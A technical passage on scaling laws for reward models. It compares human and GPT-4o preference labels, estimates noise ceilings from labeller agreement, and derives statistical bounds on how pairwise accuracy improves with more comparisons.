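Systematic mistakes are harder to overcome by adding data. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *CHEEMS*, compared human and GPT-4o labels on Chinese prompts. Their test set has about 17,600 comparisons derived from human judgements, including 7,838 that use prompts from public datasets and 9,762 that use instructions written by real users.

The study first confirmed the general trends. Accuracy rose on both parts of the test set with more training data, and it rose substantially as the model grew from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Because this range covers about seven doublings within one model family, the result is one of the clearer pieces of evidence that larger reward models predict human choices better.

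Their 72-billion-parameter models then showed how much the source of the labels matters.

| Training labels | Comparisons | Public prompts | User instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 37,618 | 85.2% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4o, unfiltered | 332,370 | 77.8% | 74.3% |
| GPT-4o, filtered and balanced by length | Fewer than 332,370 | 83.7% | 82.6% |
| People and filtered GPT-4o | Both of the above | 85.7% | 83.2% |

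The unfiltered GPT-4o labels gave results about eight points worse than the human labels, although there were almost nine times as many of them. Most of the difference disappeared when Wen and colleagues removed inconsistent GPT-4o labels, using a reward model trained on the human labels, and balanced the number of pairs won by the longer and shorter responses. Adding the filtered labels to the human ones raised accuracy by less than one point. Human labels had an advantage in this test because the annotators followed the same procedure for the training and test data.

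These datasets also contain less independent information than the number of comparisons suggests. The 37,618 human comparisons came from 3,260 prompts, with about five responses each. Someone who ranks five responses produces ten comparisons, but if A beats B and B beats C, the comparison between A and C adds little. Many theorems assume n independent comparisons, and it's not obvious whether n here should be closer to the number of comparisons or the number of prompts.

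### Do larger reward models still do better?

Published accuracies for models of different sizes allow a rough check on the early estimates of 0.4 to 1.8 points per doubling of parameters. The first three rows below use Wang and colleagues' style-corrected results for models without forum pretraining. The other rows use Wen and colleagues' results for language models acting as judges, which write out which response is better instead of scoring each one.

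| Models | Parameters | Tests | Points per doubling of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, trained on HelpSteer2 | 7 to 72 billion | Objective sets; Chatbot Arena | 0.7; 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5, trained on UltraFeedback | 7 to 72 billion | Objective sets; Chatbot Arena | 1.2; 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5, trained on RLHFlow data | 7 to 72 billion | Objective sets; Chatbot Arena | 1.7; 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, as a judge | 7 to 72 billion | Chinese public prompts; user instructions | 0.6; 1.2 |
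| Skywork-Critic | 8 to 70 billion | Chinese public prompts; user instructions | 0.9; 1.1 |
| CompassJudger | 14 to 32 billion | Chinese public prompts; user instructions | −0.3; −0.6 |

Most of the gains fall within the early range. On Chatbot Arena comparisons, which are the closest match to Anthropic's crowdworker data, the gains of 0.4 to 0.6 points are similar to the 0.5 in Anthropic's fit. Gains are larger on objective tests, perhaps because a bigger language model is better at telling whether an answer is correct. The larger CompassJudger scored less than a point below the smaller one on each set.

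The objective results also complicate the claim that larger models gain less from data. Moving from HelpSteer2 to the RLHFlow collection raised the 72-billion-parameter model's average by 8.4 points and the 7-billion-parameter model's by 5.1. Shen and colleagues had found the opposite, but they measured accuracy on the same dataset the model was trained on. The larger model may have little left to learn about the preferences in a particular dataset but be better at applying what it has learned to mathematics or code.

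Every row except the first three compares finished products, whose developers may have used different training methods for each size. The first three are better controlled, although each slope still comes from only two models. None of them can show whether the gain from each doubling is steady.

### A power law without human labels

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest published scaling exponents for a reward model. Its method, POLAR, first trains a model to recognise whether two responses came from the same language model. This step needs no human labels, so the researchers could generate as much training data as they wanted.

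Each training example contains a prompt and three responses, two from language model A and one from language model B. The reward model takes A's first response as a reference and scores the other two. Training uses the Bradley–Terry loss to make the model score A's second response higher than B's. People rank responses only after this training, to teach the model which differences matter to them.

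Dou and colleagues trained five models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters and fitted the validation loss L as

L = 0.9·N^(−0.0425) and L = 2.4·C^(−0.0342),

where N is the number of parameters and C is the amount of computation. Each doubling of parameters therefore reduces the loss by 2.9%, and each doubling of computation reduces it by 2.3%. Going from 50 million to 1 billion parameters lowers the loss from about 0.42 to 0.37.

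Both fits explain about 99% of the variation in the measured losses (R² ≈ 0.99). But a straight line against the logarithm of N, drawn between the two endpoints, stays within 0.001 of the fitted power law. The formula also has no constant term, so it predicts that the loss will eventually approach zero, which can't be right if two different language models sometimes write the same response.

These exponents aren't comparable with an exponent for excess error on human comparisons. They describe how log loss on a different task changes with model size and computation, not with the number of comparisons. Dou and colleagues made sure data was plentiful and didn't report a separate exponent for the amount of data.

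The smooth fall in loss also didn't lead to a similar gain in accuracy. After training on human rankings, the versions with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters predicted preferences about equally well. On science and technology prompts, they beat the best competing reward model by 24.9 and 26.2 points respectively, a difference of 1.3 points for a nearly fourfold increase in size. Even models that skipped the first stage were competitive on the preference test.

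Size mattered more when Dou and colleagues used the reward models to train other language models, so pairwise accuracy may miss some of the benefits of size. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 56.3% on 20 benchmarks after training with the larger POLAR model and 52.7% with the smaller one, though the differences for three other language models were below two points. They also tested two older pairs of reward models, InternLM2-Reward with 7 and 20 billion parameters and Skywork-Reward with 8 and 27 billion. The larger model gave better results in seven of eight cases, but by only half a point on average.

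### Judges that write a verdict

The newest fits cover generative reward models, which read two responses and write a verdict on which is better. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studies them on creative writing, with judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on votes for stories on Reddit, served as the gold model. It agreed with 79% of held-out vote-based labels, then labeled the training data for the smaller judges.

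Despite the title, the fits describe the quality of stories written by language models trained on the judges' verdicts, not the accuracy of the judges. Quality is measured in Elo points, the rating system used in chess. For judges that answer without reasoning first, each doubling of the judge's size was associated with a gain of 136 points, which means the gold model prefers the better-trained writer about 69% of the time. Each doubling of the writer's size was associated with a gain of 176 points. For judges that write out their reasoning, the gains were 116 points for doubling the judge and 119 for doubling the writer.

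Raychev and colleagues warn against treating these numbers as a general law. They fitted six coefficients to 16 combinations of judge, writer and method, without repeating runs to measure random variation. They also used the gold model to choose the best points in each run and to score them. When a different AI judge compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of training, it preferred the story from the group without reasoning 42 times, which is too close to half to confirm the gold model's ranking.

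More accurate judges didn't always train better writing models. Judges that reasoned before judging agreed with the gold model more often at every size, but those that didn't produced better peak results in seven of eight matched comparisons. One reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy also trained a better writing model than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy.

Raychev and colleagues report that judge's accuracy every 50 training steps, which gives a short learning curve. Accuracy rose from 61.5% at step 50 to 64.5% at step 100, 71.5% at step 200 and 82.3% at step 300. The first doubling of training added three points and the next added seven, so the gain per doubling grew. If the run used the usual 16 prompts per step, it had covered only about 4,800 prompts by step 300. The flat start in the earlier experiment with gold-model labels occurred at a similar scale, below about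 2,000 comparisons. The training methods are very different, but both curves look more like the start of an S-shaped curve than a straight line.

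## What exponent do the measured curves imply?

Converting a gain in points per doubling into an exponent requires a value for the noise ceiling. Nobody knows the ceiling exactly, and changing the assumed value by a few points can give a very different exponent for the same measured gain.

### Three exponents from one gain

In the Reddit study, a gain of 1.1 points per doubling comes to 3.3 points between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, an eightfold increase. Suppose the excess error is E points at 8,000 comparisons and follows a power law with exponent a. At 64,000 comparisons it is E·8^(−a), so

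E − E·8^(−a) = 3.3, which gives a = −ln(1 − 3.3/E) / ln 8.

The table applies this to a reward model with 70% accuracy at 8,000 comparisons (an invented round number) under three possible ceilings. The last three columns give the points gained at each doubling.

| Ceiling | Excess error at 8,000 | Exponent | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75.1% | 5.1 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.75 |
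| 80% | 10 | 0.19 | 1.25 | 1.1 | 0.96 |
| 100% | 30 | 0.056 | 1.14 | 1.1 | 1.06 |
| Log-linear gain | Any | None | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Fitting a power law to the raw error, without subtracting the part that comes from disagreement, is the same as using the 100% row and gives a very small exponent. All four curves start and end at the same accuracies and stay within 0.4 points of the straight line.

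Even knowing the ceiling wouldn't be enough to determine the exponent, because the model also has approximation error. Suppose the ceiling is 80% but the model could never exceed 75.1%, however much data it had. If its excess error falls from 10 points to 6.7, the exponent looks like 0.19. But its estimation error falls from 5.1 points to 1.8, which gives an exponent of 0.50, and this is the exponent that a theorem about estimation error predicts.

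A short calculation shows why small exponents look log-linear. Let n be the size of the dataset as a multiple of the smallest one, so that n runs from 1 to 8, and let g be the excess error at n = 1. Then

g·n^(−a) = g·e^(−a ln n) ≈ g·(1 − a ln n) when a ln n is small.

The expression on the right falls by g·a·ln 2 with every doubling, so the gain is log-linear. In the 100% row, a ln 8 is 0.12, and the approximation is off by 0.2 points at the end of the range. In the 75.1% row, a ln 8 is 1.04, and the approximation puts the excess error just below zero, but the true value is 1.8 points.

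The slope of a nearly straight curve therefore determines only the product g·a, so doubling the assumed excess error g and halving the exponent a gives almost the same line. The two cases differ in how much the curve bends. The bend comes mainly from the next term of the expansion, g·(a ln n)²/2, which halves when g doubles and the slope stays fixed.

### A ceiling from labeller agreement

Developers rarely estimate a noise ceiling, but many report how often two people agree. Suppose that any person who labels a given pair picks the more popular response with probability m, which is at least 1/2. The ceiling is then the average of m over all pairs. Two independent labels agree with probability m² + (1 − m)². Both quantities become simpler with u = 2m − 1, which is 0 when people split evenly and 1 when they are unanimous:

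best accuracy on the pair = (1 + u)/2, and chance that two labels agree = (1 + u²)/2.

If the average agreement is q, the average of u² is 2q − 1. Because u lies between 0 and 1, u² is never larger than u, so the average of u is at least 2q − 1. The average of u also can't exceed the square root of the average of u², so it is at most √(2q − 1). Therefore

q ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2q − 1))/2.

The Reddit study's researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, which implies a ceiling between 73% and 84%. The ceiling would be 73% if people were unanimous on 46% of pairs and split evenly on the rest, and 84% if they split 84 to 16 on every pair. Allowing for one standard error in the agreement rate, which is four points, widens the range to between 69% and 87%.

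The agreement rate is thus the lowest value the ceiling can take, though people often treat it as the highest. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) uses simulations to show that a model can agree with an annotator more often than a second annotator does. Stiennon and colleagues' appendix contains real examples, and also shows how often a labeller agreed with the majority vote of several others. If the labels are independent, a majority vote is another predictor, so its expected accuracy can't exceed the ceiling.

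| Summaries in the comparison | Two labellers agree | Ceiling implied by agreement | Reward model, 6.7 billion parameters | Majority vote of other labellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model | 68.6% | 68.6–80.5% | 70.8% | 74.4% |
| Reddit, 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model | 70.8% | 70.8–82.2% | 69.7% | 73.1% |
| Reddit, 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback | 60.4% | 60.4–72.8% | 62.3% | 66.0% |
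| News, 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model | 66.9% | 66.9–79.1% | 66.5% | 74.5% |

The reward model matched labels more often than a second labeller did in two of the four sets, but the majority vote beat the reward model in all four. The ceiling also depends on which summaries people compare, since labellers agreed least about summaries from the most heavily trained model. The first row is the only one where every standard error is two points or less. In that row, the majority vote raises the bottom of the range, so the ceiling is probably between about 74% and 80%.

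The benefit of pooling votes suggests that the ceiling lies towards the upper end of that range, though the sampling error is large enough to allow a lower one. If all disagreement came from evenly split pairs, a majority vote would predict the next label no better than a single vote does. If every pair had the same split, a majority of three would match the next label 74.4% of the time, the same figure as in the table. Elsewhere in the appendix, a single labeller agreed with researchers 72% of the time and a majority of three 77%, close to the 78% that the same-split assumption predicts.

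### When annotators differ systematically

The derivation assumes that labels are independent and that everyone has the same preference probability for a given pair. The second assumption can hold even when people have firm and conflicting tastes. If a randomly chosen person labels each pair and the model has no information about who it was, m is the share of people who prefer the more popular response.

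The formula fails when a model can learn whose labels it is predicting. Suppose annotators fall into two equal groups, and members of a group always agree, but the groups disagree on half of all pairs. Two random labels for the same pair then agree 75% of the time, and the formula gives an accuracy ceiling between 75% and 85%. A model that could tell which group labelled each pair could reach 100%.

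*Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* describes a 2024 example in which models that classified brain recordings as normal or abnormal exceeded the usual agreement between experts on one dataset. They did so because a single team had labelled all of it and the models learned that team's judgement. Something similar could happen with Anthropic's helpfulness data. The crowdworkers who wrote the conversations also chose the better responses, so the text may contain clues about who labelled it.

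Anthropic's figures suggest that the simple formula does fail there. The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers would put the ceiling at no more than 75.5%. The fit by Bai and colleagues gives their largest model nearly 72% accuracy at 80,000 comparisons, leaving at most four points of excess error. A gain of 1.0 points per doubling would then imply an exponent of about 0.4 or more at that dataset size. But a power law with that exponent would have produced gains of more than two points per doubling at around 10,000 comparisons, while the log-linear fit has the same gain at every doubling. More likely, crowdworkers' labels are more predictable than their agreement with researchers suggests.

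Repeated labels are direct evidence that people differ in consistent ways. If everyone had the same probability for each item and labelled it independently each time, annotators would agree with their own earlier labels no more often than with other people's. In *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), self-agreement was higher in nearly every dataset, although remembering an earlier answer could also cause this. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that repeated ratings of the same chatbot response often form separate, polarised groups. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some annotators answer without having a preference. This may also explain some of the disagreement, and random answers of this kind would push the ceiling towards the lower end of the range.

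The Reddit study's agreement rates are also hard to reconcile with the assumptions. With independent labels on the same pairs, two groups can't agree with each other more often than the average of their internal agreement rates. On the first set in the table, labellers agreed among themselves 68.6% of the time and researchers about 73%, so the two groups should agree with each other at most 71% of the time, but they agreed 77.7% of the time. The gap is about two standard errors, and the three rates may come from different subsets of the pairs, which would be enough to explain the gap.

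### Ceilings from repeated labels

Asking several people about every pair gives a more direct estimate. If a share η of people prefer the first response, the unavoidable error on that pair is the smaller of η and 1 − η. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) studies the effect of estimating η from only a few labels per item. On average, the estimated error is never too high and usually too low, so the estimated accuracy ceiling is usually too high.

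With two labels per pair, the minority share is 0 when the labels agree and 1/2 when they don't. At 73% agreement, it averages 13.5%. This bias raises the implied ceiling to 86.5%, above the 84% limit derived earlier. Adding labels reduces the bias quickly when most people agree and slowly when they are evenly split. If every pair had an 84-to-16 split, five labels per pair would overstate the ceiling by only about 0.8 points.

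The people who provide the repeated labels also have to resemble those who provided the original ones. Ushio and colleagues give the example of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The original annotators saw full-size pictures, but a later team collected about 50 labels per image from annotators who saw only the shrunken versions. As a result, the simple estimate of the unavoidable error was higher than the 0.05% error of an existing vision model, which is impossible if both refer to the same labels. Ushio and colleagues correct for this by adjusting the repeated labels to fit one original label per image. The correction works as long as the repeated labels rank the images correctly from least to most likely to be positive.

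The choice of estimator can matter even more. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) estimates the unavoidable error for GoEmotions, a dataset of text labelled by emotion. For the most accurate of five models, annotator disagreement accounts for 39% of the errors under one estimator and practically all of them under another.

No one appears to have published such an estimate for preference data in 2025 or 2026, though suitable data exist. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four public datasets of about 8,000 to 40,000 examples, with several annotations per comparison, to train reward models that represent uncertainty. Researchers could use the same annotations to estimate a ceiling on accuracy. This would be useful because more training or a larger model is unlikely to help when accuracy is already close to the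 ceiling, as Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama explain in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026).

### A rough exponent for the Reddit study

We can roughly estimate the exponent from the first row of the agreement table. The reward model with 6.7 billion parameters reached 70.8% accuracy after training on about 65,000 comparisons. If it gained 3.3 points between 8,000 and 65,000 comparisons, its accuracy at 8,000 was 67.5%. With a ceiling of 80.5%, the excess error at 8,000 comparisons would be 13 points and the exponent would be 0.14. With a ceiling of 74.4%, the accuracy of the majority vote, the excess error would be 6.9 points and the exponent would be 0.31.

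This range understates the uncertainty. The majority vote's accuracy has a standard error of two points, and a ceiling of 72.4% would raise the exponent to 0.54. The slope of 1.1 is also an average over models and comes from a different set of comparisons, some of which may have been easier. If the researchers measured the slope on the high-confidence labels they used for model selection, where they expected 80% agreement, the ceiling could be between 80% and 89%. These data favour an exponent below 1/2 but don't rule out 1/2, especially for the estimation error alone.

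### Can a test set tell the curves apart?

An accuracy measured on 5,000 test comparisons has a standard error of about 0.65 points, which is large compared with the differences between the curves. To tell an exponent of 1/2 from a log-linear gain, experimenters would have to determine whether the first doubling adds 0.75 points more than the third.

Testing every model on the same comparisons makes differences in accuracy more precise, because hard pairs lower all the scores together. When two reward models rank a pair differently, exactly one of them matches the label. The standard error of the difference in their accuracies is therefore about √(D/N), where D is the share of pairs they rank differently and N is the number of test comparisons. The Reddit study's reward models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters ranked 21.2% of pairs differently on the first set. With 5,000 test comparisons,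 the standard error is 0.65 percentage points, compared with 0.92 if each model had its own test set of the same size.

That agrees with a rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), which compared many pairs of language models. On most benchmarks, the variance of the difference between two models was about the same as the variance of one model's score. Pairing helps more when the models make similar mistakes. It reduces the variance by a third in an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026), it reduced the standard error of a change in accuracy by about 40% for digitally corrupted images but by less than 10% in the most extreme conditions. Two reward models of the same size, trained on overlapping data, might rank only 10% of pairs differently, which would lower the standard error to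 0.45 points.

Pairing still isn't enough to show the bend over three doublings. Comparing the first gain with the third involves four models. If each pair of models ranks 21% of the test pairs differently, the standard error of that comparison is 0.92 points, which is larger than the 0.75-point difference to be detected. Making the difference twice its standard error would take about 30,000 test comparisons. Some recent test sets are far smaller. *DualEval* (2026) reports reward-model accuracy on 120 to 376 human comparisons per subject, with standard errors of two to four points. Test sets of this size can reveal a 15-point gap between two products, but not the effect of doubling the data.

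Two other sources of noise make the problem harder. First, test comparisons that share a prompt are not fully independent. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes how to correct for this when comparing several models. Second, training varies from run to run, though averaging can reduce this noise. In one of Wang's examples, with 500 programming problems, averaging each model's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference between two models from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5. Even a smooth curve may be inaccurate, because every point on it is measured with the same test comparisons, which could make all the points too high or too low.

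A wider range of data would separate the curves better than a larger test set would. The next table extends the four curves beyond the range of the Reddit study and gives the change in accuracy, in points, from the value at 8,000 comparisons.

| Comparisons | Log-linear | Exponent 0.056 | Exponent 0.19 | Exponent 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −3.3 | −3.7 | −4.9 | −9.3 |
| 64,000 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
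| 512,000 | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 4.1 million | 9.9 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 4.9 |

If the experiment were extended to 512,000 training comparisons, with 5,000 test comparisons, the predictions of an exponent of 1/2 and a log-linear gain would differ by about two standard errors. Distinguishing an exponent of 0.19 from a log-linear gain equally well would take about six million training comparisons. Using smaller training sets instead would require less data, because the curves differ by up to six points at 1,000 comparisons. But none of these formulas describes a flat start like the one in the experiment with gold-model labels.

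Recent studies haven't settled the question. No reward-model accuracy curve from 2025 or 2026 appears to include an explicit asymptote, and the power laws fitted by Dou and colleagues have none either. The most suitable experiment is in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, which covers 600 to 300,000 comparisons, or about nine doublings. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels. In the noisy version, the researchers drew each label at random from that model's Bradley–Terry probabilities, which are known, so the noise ceiling could be calculated exactly. But they fitted their formulas to the reward of the selected responses, not to pairwise accuracy.

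## What rates do the standard bounds give?

Minimising the log loss is called maximum likelihood because it picks the reward model that makes the observed labels most probable. Three standard methods bound that model's error after n comparisons. Uniform convergence gives an exponent of 1/4 for pairwise accuracy. An analysis for fixed features and a more general one that counts the functions in the class both give 1/2. All three bound the log loss or something close to it, so we first need to convert log loss into accuracy.

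### From log loss to accuracy

Suppose a share p of people prefer the first response in a pair, and the reward model predicts a probability of q. The model's average log loss on this pair exceeds the lowest possible loss by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p, q) = p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The average of this quantity over all pairs is the excess log loss, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that minimising the Bradley–Terry log loss always minimises this average, even when no reward function can reproduce people's preferences exactly.

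The model loses accuracy on the pair only if it ranks the less popular response higher. Its accuracy is then |2p − 1| below the noise ceiling, which is 20 points if people split 60 to 40. Since p and q are on opposite sides of 1/2, this loss is at most 2|p − q|. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, KL(p, q) is at least 2(p − q)². Therefore

excess error on the pair ≤ 2|p − q| ≤ √(2·KL(p, q)).

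The square root is a concave function, so the inequality also holds for averages over many pairs:

excess error ≤ √(2 × excess log loss).

The bound on excess error scales with the square root of excess log loss, so its exponent is half as large. The bound falls as n^(−1/4) if excess log loss falls as n^(−1/2), and as n^(−1/2) if excess log loss falls as 1/n.

The conversion can be almost exact. If people split 60 to 40 and the model predicts just under 50%, the excess log loss is 0.0201 nats, for which the formula allows 20.1 points of excess error. The true figure is 20. But the conversion can be far too pessimistic. Doubling the scores in the earlier example changed no rankings but raised the log loss from 0.582 to 0.665, and the formula would allow 41 points of excess error for that increase.

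It also requires a log loss very close to the best possible. The loss must be within 0.00125 nats of the best to guarantee at most five percentage points of excess error, and within 0.00005 nats to guarantee at most one.

### Uniform convergence

Suppose uniform convergence keeps training loss within ε of population loss for every function in the class. The trained model has the lowest training loss, so its population loss is at most 2ε above the lowest in the class. For standard classes, ε is of order √(C/n), where C measures the complexity of the class. Without approximation error, the accuracy exponent is therefore 1/4.

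Rademacher complexity, a common measure of a function class's complexity, is how closely some function in the class can match random plus and minus signs attached to the n examples. A linear reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. If the feature vector has length at most L and the weight vector has length at most B, every score lies between −LB and LB. A textbook calculation then bounds the expected excess log loss by 4LB/√n, regardless of the number of features.

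With LB = 1 and 64,000 comparisons, the bound is 0.016 nats, which means at most 18 points of excess error. With 8,000 comparisons, the error bound is 30 points, so eight times as much data lowers it by only 40%. Halving the error bound takes 16 times as much data.

An exponent of 1/4 is within the rough range estimated earlier for the Reddit study. That doesn't make it a good forecast, because a sharper analysis of the same training method gives a larger exponent. Uniform convergence gives a slow rate because it has to hold for every function in the class, including those far from the best one.

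The training loss is more informative about functions close to the best one. Suppose a candidate's reward gaps (the differences between the scores of two responses) are typically wrong by s. The population log loss is flat at its minimum, so the candidate's loss exceeds that minimum by order s². The noise in the training-loss difference between the candidate and the best function is of order s/√n. The candidate can therefore have the lower training loss only if s² is below about s/√n, which means that s is below about 1/√n and the excess log loss is below about 1/n.

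Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, use this kind of argument, called localisation, for reward models trained on numerical ratings with a squared loss. Ignoring constants, they show that the excess loss r satisfies

r ≤ √(v·r) + v,

where v is proportional to 1/n and to the logarithm of the number of functions in the class. The inequality fails once r is more than a fixed multiple of v, so the excess loss must also shrink as 1/n.

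### Maximum likelihood with fixed features

Zhu and colleagues reach the same rate for preference labels. They assume a linear reward with d known features, such as the internal state of a frozen language model. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, because developers often train the features too. Their result for nonlinear rewards contains an error term that doesn't shrink as n grows.

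Write xᵢ for the difference between the two feature vectors in comparison i, θ* for the true weights and θ̂ for the fitted ones. If the feature differences span all the directions in which the weights can vary, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

√( (1/n)·Σᵢ ((θ̂ − θ*)·xᵢ)² ) ≤ c·√( (d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n) ),

where c is a constant. The left side is the root-mean-square error in the reward gaps of the training pairs. The lemma defines

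γ = 1 / (2 + e^(−LB) + e^(LB)).

The proof uses 2LB instead of LB. This is safer because two scores between −LB and LB can differ by as much as 2LB. With 2LB, γ is the smallest value of q(1 − q) over all probabilities q that the model could predict. It is at most 1/4, and it is 0.09 if the highest probability the model can predict is 90%.

The proof compares the curvature of the training loss with its slope. If the fitted weights have a root-mean-square gap error of s, the curvature alone raises the training loss by at least γs²/2 above its value at the true weights. But the fitted weights minimize the training loss, so the slope at the true weights must offset this increase.

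With unlimited data that slope would be zero. With n comparisons, it is an average of n independent errors, each equal to a feature difference multiplied by the gap between a label and its true probability. Each of the d directions contributes a variance of at most 1/(4n), once we scale it by the spread of the features. The slope is therefore typically no larger than √(d/(4n)), and it can lower the loss by at most s times that amount. So

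γs²/2 ≤ s·√(d/(4n)), which gives s ≤ √(d/n)/γ.

The ln(1/δ) term in the full result allows for unlucky samples. An error of s in a reward gap changes the predicted probability by at most s/4, so the excess error is at most s/2 and the accuracy exponent is 1/2.

This bound applies to the training pairs. When n is much larger than d, new comparisons from the same source have a similar mix of feature differences, so the same rate applies to held-out accuracy. Using the scores to choose responses also requires good coverage, meaning that the training comparisons vary enough in the feature directions that distinguish the best responses.

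Zhu and colleagues show what can happen otherwise, using a problem with four possible responses. All but one of the comparisons are between the same two responses, and the remaining one involves a third. A policy that picks the highest-scoring response then loses at least 0.1 units of reward on average, however many comparisons there are. A test set from the same source would hardly reveal this loss, because almost all of its comparisons would be between those two responses.

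When people rank several responses to a prompt and developers split the rankings into pairs, Zhu and colleagues' bound has the same form, but n is the number of rankings, not pairs. For the human-labelled Chinese data of Wen and colleagues, n would be 3,260 prompts instead of 37,618 comparisons, which makes the bound 3.4 times as large.

In Lee and colleagues' pairwise bound for a finite class, one term shrinks as the number of prompts grows, and the others shrink as the total number of rated responses grows. Collecting more responses to the same prompts therefore reduces the effect of noisy ratings but doesn't remove the need for new prompts.

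### Maximum likelihood for general classes

Counting functions gives a similar result without assuming that rewards are linear. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) measure the size of a class of reward functions by its bracketing number. An ε-bracket is a lower and an upper function whose differences on the two possible labels add up to at most ε for every pair of responses. The bracketing number N(ε) is the smallest number of ε-brackets needed so that each reward function in the class has its predicted probabilities inside one of them.

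If the class contains the true reward function, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

average of (2|p − q|)² ≤ c·ln(N(1/n)/δ) / n.

The proof starts with the ratio between the probability of the observed labels under some wrong reward function and their probability under the true one. This ratio has expected value 1, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. Applying this to all N brackets at once raises the threshold from 1/δ to about N/δ. With high probability, no function in the class has a total log-likelihood more than about ln(N/δ) above that of the true one, or ln(N/δ)/n per comparison. A second lemma converts this into the bound on predicted probabilities.

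Excess error is at most the average of 2|p − q|, so it is at most a constant times the square root of the bound. The accuracy exponent is therefore 1/2, apart from a slowly growing logarithm. Bounded rewards keep the predicted probabilities away from 0 and 1, so the excess log loss is also of order ln N(1/n)/n.

For linear rewards, ln N(1/n) is at most of order d·ln(BLn), which gives nearly the same rate as the fixed-feature analysis. The bound has no factor of 1/γ because it concerns probabilities. The factor reappears when Zhan and colleagues convert probabilities into rewards to judge policies.

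### The worst case

Without further assumptions, no method can improve on the d/n rate for squared error in reward gaps. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) prove this in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* for d items, each with its own quality score, when the researcher chooses the pairs in advance. They measure the error in score gaps, weighted by how often each pair appears. Once n is large enough, every method's expected squared error is at least a constant times d/n for some set of true scores. Maximum likelihood achieves this rate, with a constant that depends on the range of the scores.

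This result holds for any choice of pairs, provided that the comparisons link all the items. The choice of pairs does affect errors in the individual scores, and *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) notes that bounds of this kind are not sharp in general.

A bound on score gaps doesn't directly limit accuracy, but a simple example shows that the worst-case exponent for excess error is also 1/2. Suppose 64,000 comparisons are spread evenly among 4,096 separate pairs of responses, each pair with its own feature, so that each pair gets about 15 labels. In each pair, a coin flip determines which response 60% of people prefer.

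Labels on one pair give no information about the others, so the best method is to follow the majority within each pair. With 15 labels per pair, the majority is wrong 21% of the time. Each mistake lowers accuracy on that pair by 20 points, so the average excess error is 4.3 points. With 8,000 comparisons, each pair has only about two labels. The worst split is then 75 to 25, and the excess error is 12.5 points. Eight times as much data therefore reduces the worst-case excess error by a factor of 2.9, close to the √8 ≈ 2.8 expected from an exponent of 1/2.

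A margin condition, which limits how many pairs are nearly evenly split, can raise the exponent above 1/2, but the faster predicted rate is then even further from the slow gains experimenters have measured.

### What the bounds guarantee at 64,000 comparisons

The exponents describe how fast a bound falls, but not whether it is useful at a given sample size. For a linear head trained on 64,000 comparisons with 4,096 features, the width of the internal state in the language model Llama 3.1 8B, √(d/n) is about 0.25. Since 1/γ is at least 4, the fixed-feature bound on the reward-gap error is at least about 1, before other constants. That allows about 50 points of excess error.

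Random guessing has at most 50 points of excess error, so the bound is vacuous. The calculated bound is also too low, because it uses γ = 1/4, which holds only when every reward is the same. If the model can predict probabilities up to 90%, the bound rises to about 140 points.

The bracketing bound is no better. With 16-bit weights there are 2^(16 × 4,096) possible heads, a number whose natural logarithm is about 45,000. If the constant c is 1, dividing this logarithm by 64,000 and taking the square root gives a bound of 84 points.

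Classical large-sample theory gives a smaller figure. When the model is correct and n is large enough, the excess log loss is about d/(2n), with no factor of 1/γ. Here that is 0.032 nats, so the excess error is at most √(d/n), or 25 points. If noise limits accuracy to 80%, this bound would guarantee only 55%. Lowering the bound to five points would take about 1.6 million comparisons.

| Analysis | Exponent for excess log loss | Exponent for accuracy | Data needed to halve the accuracy bound | Excess error with 4,096 features and 64,000 comparisons |
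|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform convergence | 1/2 | 1/4 | 16 times as much | At most 18 points if LB = 1 |
| Maximum likelihood, fixed features | 1 | 1/2 | 4 times as much | Bound of 50 points or more |
| Maximum likelihood, bracketing numbers | 1, up to a logarithm | 1/2, up to a logarithm | About 4 times as much | Bound of 84 points if c = 1 |
| Worst-case example | 1 | 1/2 | 4 times as much | At least 4 points for any method |

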